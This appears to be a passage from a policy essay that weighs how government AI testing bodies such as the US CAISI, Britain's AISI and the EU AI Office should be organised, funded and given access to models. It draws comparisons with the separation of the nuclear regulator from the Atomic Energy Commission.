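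The companies also hold most of the data, including what they trained a model on, how it behaved during training, and what millions of customers have asked it. A testing body that sees only the finished model is like a reactor inspector who can watch the plant run but cannot read its maintenance records. Article 91 of the AI Act gives the EU a right to much of this information, while American and British testers usually rely on companies to share it voluntarily.

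Section 205 required other agencies to supply the research the NRC needed, which worked because those agencies owned the laboratories. A similar clause for CAISI would give it access to DOE's weapons experts and supercomputers, but not to anything the AI companies hold. The NRC never needed section 205 to get information from reactor manufacturers, because it could refuse to license a plant until the applicant had proved it was safe. Neither CAISI nor AISI has such a power, and this seems to matter more than which department they belong to.

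Even if a law compelled access, a company could hand over its model and the listed documents without disclosing that its own engineers are worried. Even the AEC's ownership of its laboratories did not guarantee candour, as Haire's testimony showed. The EU has set up a confidential channel through which people who work with AI companies can report violations, which may prove as valuable as the power to inspect.

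### Proposals to move the testing

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create a testing programme in DOE. Developers of the largest models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, would have to take part and hand over material such as code and weights on request. A developer that released such a model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day. Congress would decide later whether models also had to pass the tests.

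There is a good case for choosing DOE, because it has the weapons experts, the secure computers and long experience of protecting secrets that other countries want to steal, which would now include model weights. The bill would also make testing a legal requirement instead of relying on companies' goodwill. But it would give AI testing to a department that is building its research programme around AI, in partnership with some of the companies it would test. If Congress later required models to pass the tests, DOE would both promote AI and license it, a combination that Congress ended for nuclear power in 1974.

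A less ambitious bill, by Representative Jay Obernolte, would keep CAISSI in the Commerce Department but establish it in law and authorise funding. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved the bill in June. CAISSI, like the NRC's research office, could then be abolished only by a new law, but it could still run short of staff. Even this limited protection would be an improvement for a centre that has had three changes of leadership in a year.

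The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, pause the development of advanced AI and outlaw systems more capable than people, according to a November article in *Reason* magazine. The department would be further from the Commerce Department's commercial interests than CAISSI is. It would also need a large technical staff almost immediately to decide which systems had the forbidden abilities, and the government has few such people to transfer. A pause might make recruitment easier, since companies would have less work for their researchers, but it would also give those researchers a reason to resent the department.

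Other plans would rely on private auditors. On 29 September Trump and the leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors will start work before anyone has fully settled what they should check. Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which according to the law firm Morrison Foerster is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, beginning in 2028.

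Auditing firms can pay more than governments and can work for several developers, so they may attract people whom CAISSI cannot. But the developer is usually the customer, so an auditor known for severity may struggle to get the next contract. The NRC's experience with SAIC shows the risk of relying on a contractor to declare its own conflicts of interest. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI could help set requirements for auditors of critical systems and that Britain's national accreditation service could certify the firms that meet them, though this would do more to address incompetence than reluctance to criticize customers.

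Their plan would also have AISI help British auditing firms grow, in an industry that the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. AISI would then be promoting an industry of its own, though one that sells safety checks rather than AI models, and it might become reluctant to say that the checks were not working.

### A separated body with borrowed computers

Suppose Congress took CAISI out of the Commerce Department and made it an independent commission with the same staff and budget. A company plans to release a model in 28 days, and the commission wants to know whether the model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. The figures below are invented, but the order of the steps is realistic.

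The company takes five days to agree on terms and deliver the model to a secure computer at a DOE laboratory. The computer is busy with DOE's own research until day 15. The test takes another ten days because DOE's scientists have to write the secret questions and grade the answers. DOE then needs seven days to check that the commission's report contains no secrets. The report is ready on day 32, four days after the company releases the model.

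In this example, separation has only stopped the commerce secretary from delaying or softening the report, which could matter if the secretary is eager to see the product on sale. But the company could have refused to deliver the model, and DOE controlled the computer, the questions, the graders and the release of the findings. The White House could also have asked the company to wait, as it did with the British.

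With its own secure computer, the commission could start on day 6, finish testing on day 15 and have its report on day 22, with six days to spare. But if the company withheld the model for 17 days, as happened to AISI, the report would not be ready until day 39. Money for equipment would therefore solve only the delay caused by DOE. A legal right to test before release would solve the company's delay too, because the company would have to wait for the result and would probably start pressing DOE to hurry.

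The commission would still depend on DOE's scientists. Congress could improve on section 205, which set no deadlines, by requiring DOE to lend them within a fixed time. The commission could also hire a few people with weapons experience and security clearances. A few would be enough because their job would be to notice a badly designed test or an unconvincing conclusion, and DOE could still do most of the work.

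Tests for hacking would be easier, because they need few secrets and the commission could rent ordinary computers. But three of the largest companies that rent out computers have a stake in AI. Google develops its own leading models, and Amazon and Microsoft have invested heavily in Anthropic and OpenAI. The commission would then depend on private promoters instead of a government one, although a supplier of computer time has much less influence over the result than whoever controls the questions and graders.

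### Independence, access and pay

People who want more distance between testers and politicians mostly fear that someone will suppress unwelcome results. The Associated Press reports concern that the administration could alter or mute CAISSI's findings to please the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the AP that the hope is for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to set policy. CAISSI has stopped publishing reports, which is the best evidence for this concern. Nobody has shown that political pressure was the cause, and a tiny office without a permanent head might have stopped publishing anyway. But outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, and that uncertainty itself damages a body whose main product is information.

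The same article compares AI with cars. American government researchers crash cars into walls, publish the results and set safety standards. The government can buy the cars from a dealer, so no manufacturer can punish it for a bad result by withholding the next model. AI testers have that independence only with models that are already on sale or have published weights.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) draws on nine inspection and auditing systems in other industries, including nuclear safety. They conclude that governments should do the most sensitive model tests themselves, especially those that require access to a model's internal workings, and that private auditors could handle much of the rest under public supervision. They estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the EU or the United States might need hundreds of employees for this, as it does for nuclear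 safety. By that standard, 36 evaluators are far too few. Their argument is more about capacity than separation, and it applies whichever organization employs the testers.

In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, said the government would turn AISI into a body at arm's length from ministers and give it a legal right of access by making companies' voluntary testing commitments binding. Two years later, Cavanaugh and Camilleri still describe AISI as relying on goodwill.

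The main objection to separation is that a testing body would lose the access and talent that make it useful. Companies may share a model with AISI partly because it is close to ministers whose support they want. An independent institute could offer them less. It would also depend more on the companies' goodwill, because it would have no minister to intervene if they stopped cooperating. A body independent of the government that needs the companies' permission to work could easily be less willing to criticise their models than one inside a department.

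Some people in Washington think that bringing CAISSI closer to Trump could give it more prominence and perhaps more money, according to the Associated Press. This is plausible for an office with $10 million a year, since a president who reads its reports is more likely to fund them. The licensing staff's isolation in Bethesda shows that distance from power can also lead to neglect. But a president's attention can disappear when a new president takes office, or as soon as the testers report something the White House does not want to hear.

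The objection about access is much weaker if the law requires access. The EU can fine a company that refuses, whether or not the company likes the AI Office. A developer could still keep its best model out of Europe, and the United States could press American companies not to cooperate. But most large developers want European customers, so withholding a model would be an expensive way to avoid a test.

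The objection about talent also came up in the 1950s debate over splitting the AEC, but the NRC's waste research centre later recruited good people anyway. AISI's record also suggests that freedom to hire quickly and do serious research can make up for some of the difference in pay. A government could give an independent body the same freedom even after separation. But a careless transfer could destroy that freedom if the new body had to follow ordinary civil service rules on pay and recruitment.

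Supporters of the present British arrangement can also note that AISI criticises the state of AI safety from within the government. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports AISI's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. This is a blunt statement about products that the same government is encouraging people to use. It is only moderate evidence of independence, because it supported the prime minister's case that day for an international agreement. Stronger evidence would be an AISI report that a particular model was too dangerous to release, published while the government was negotiating with its developer over an investment in Britain.
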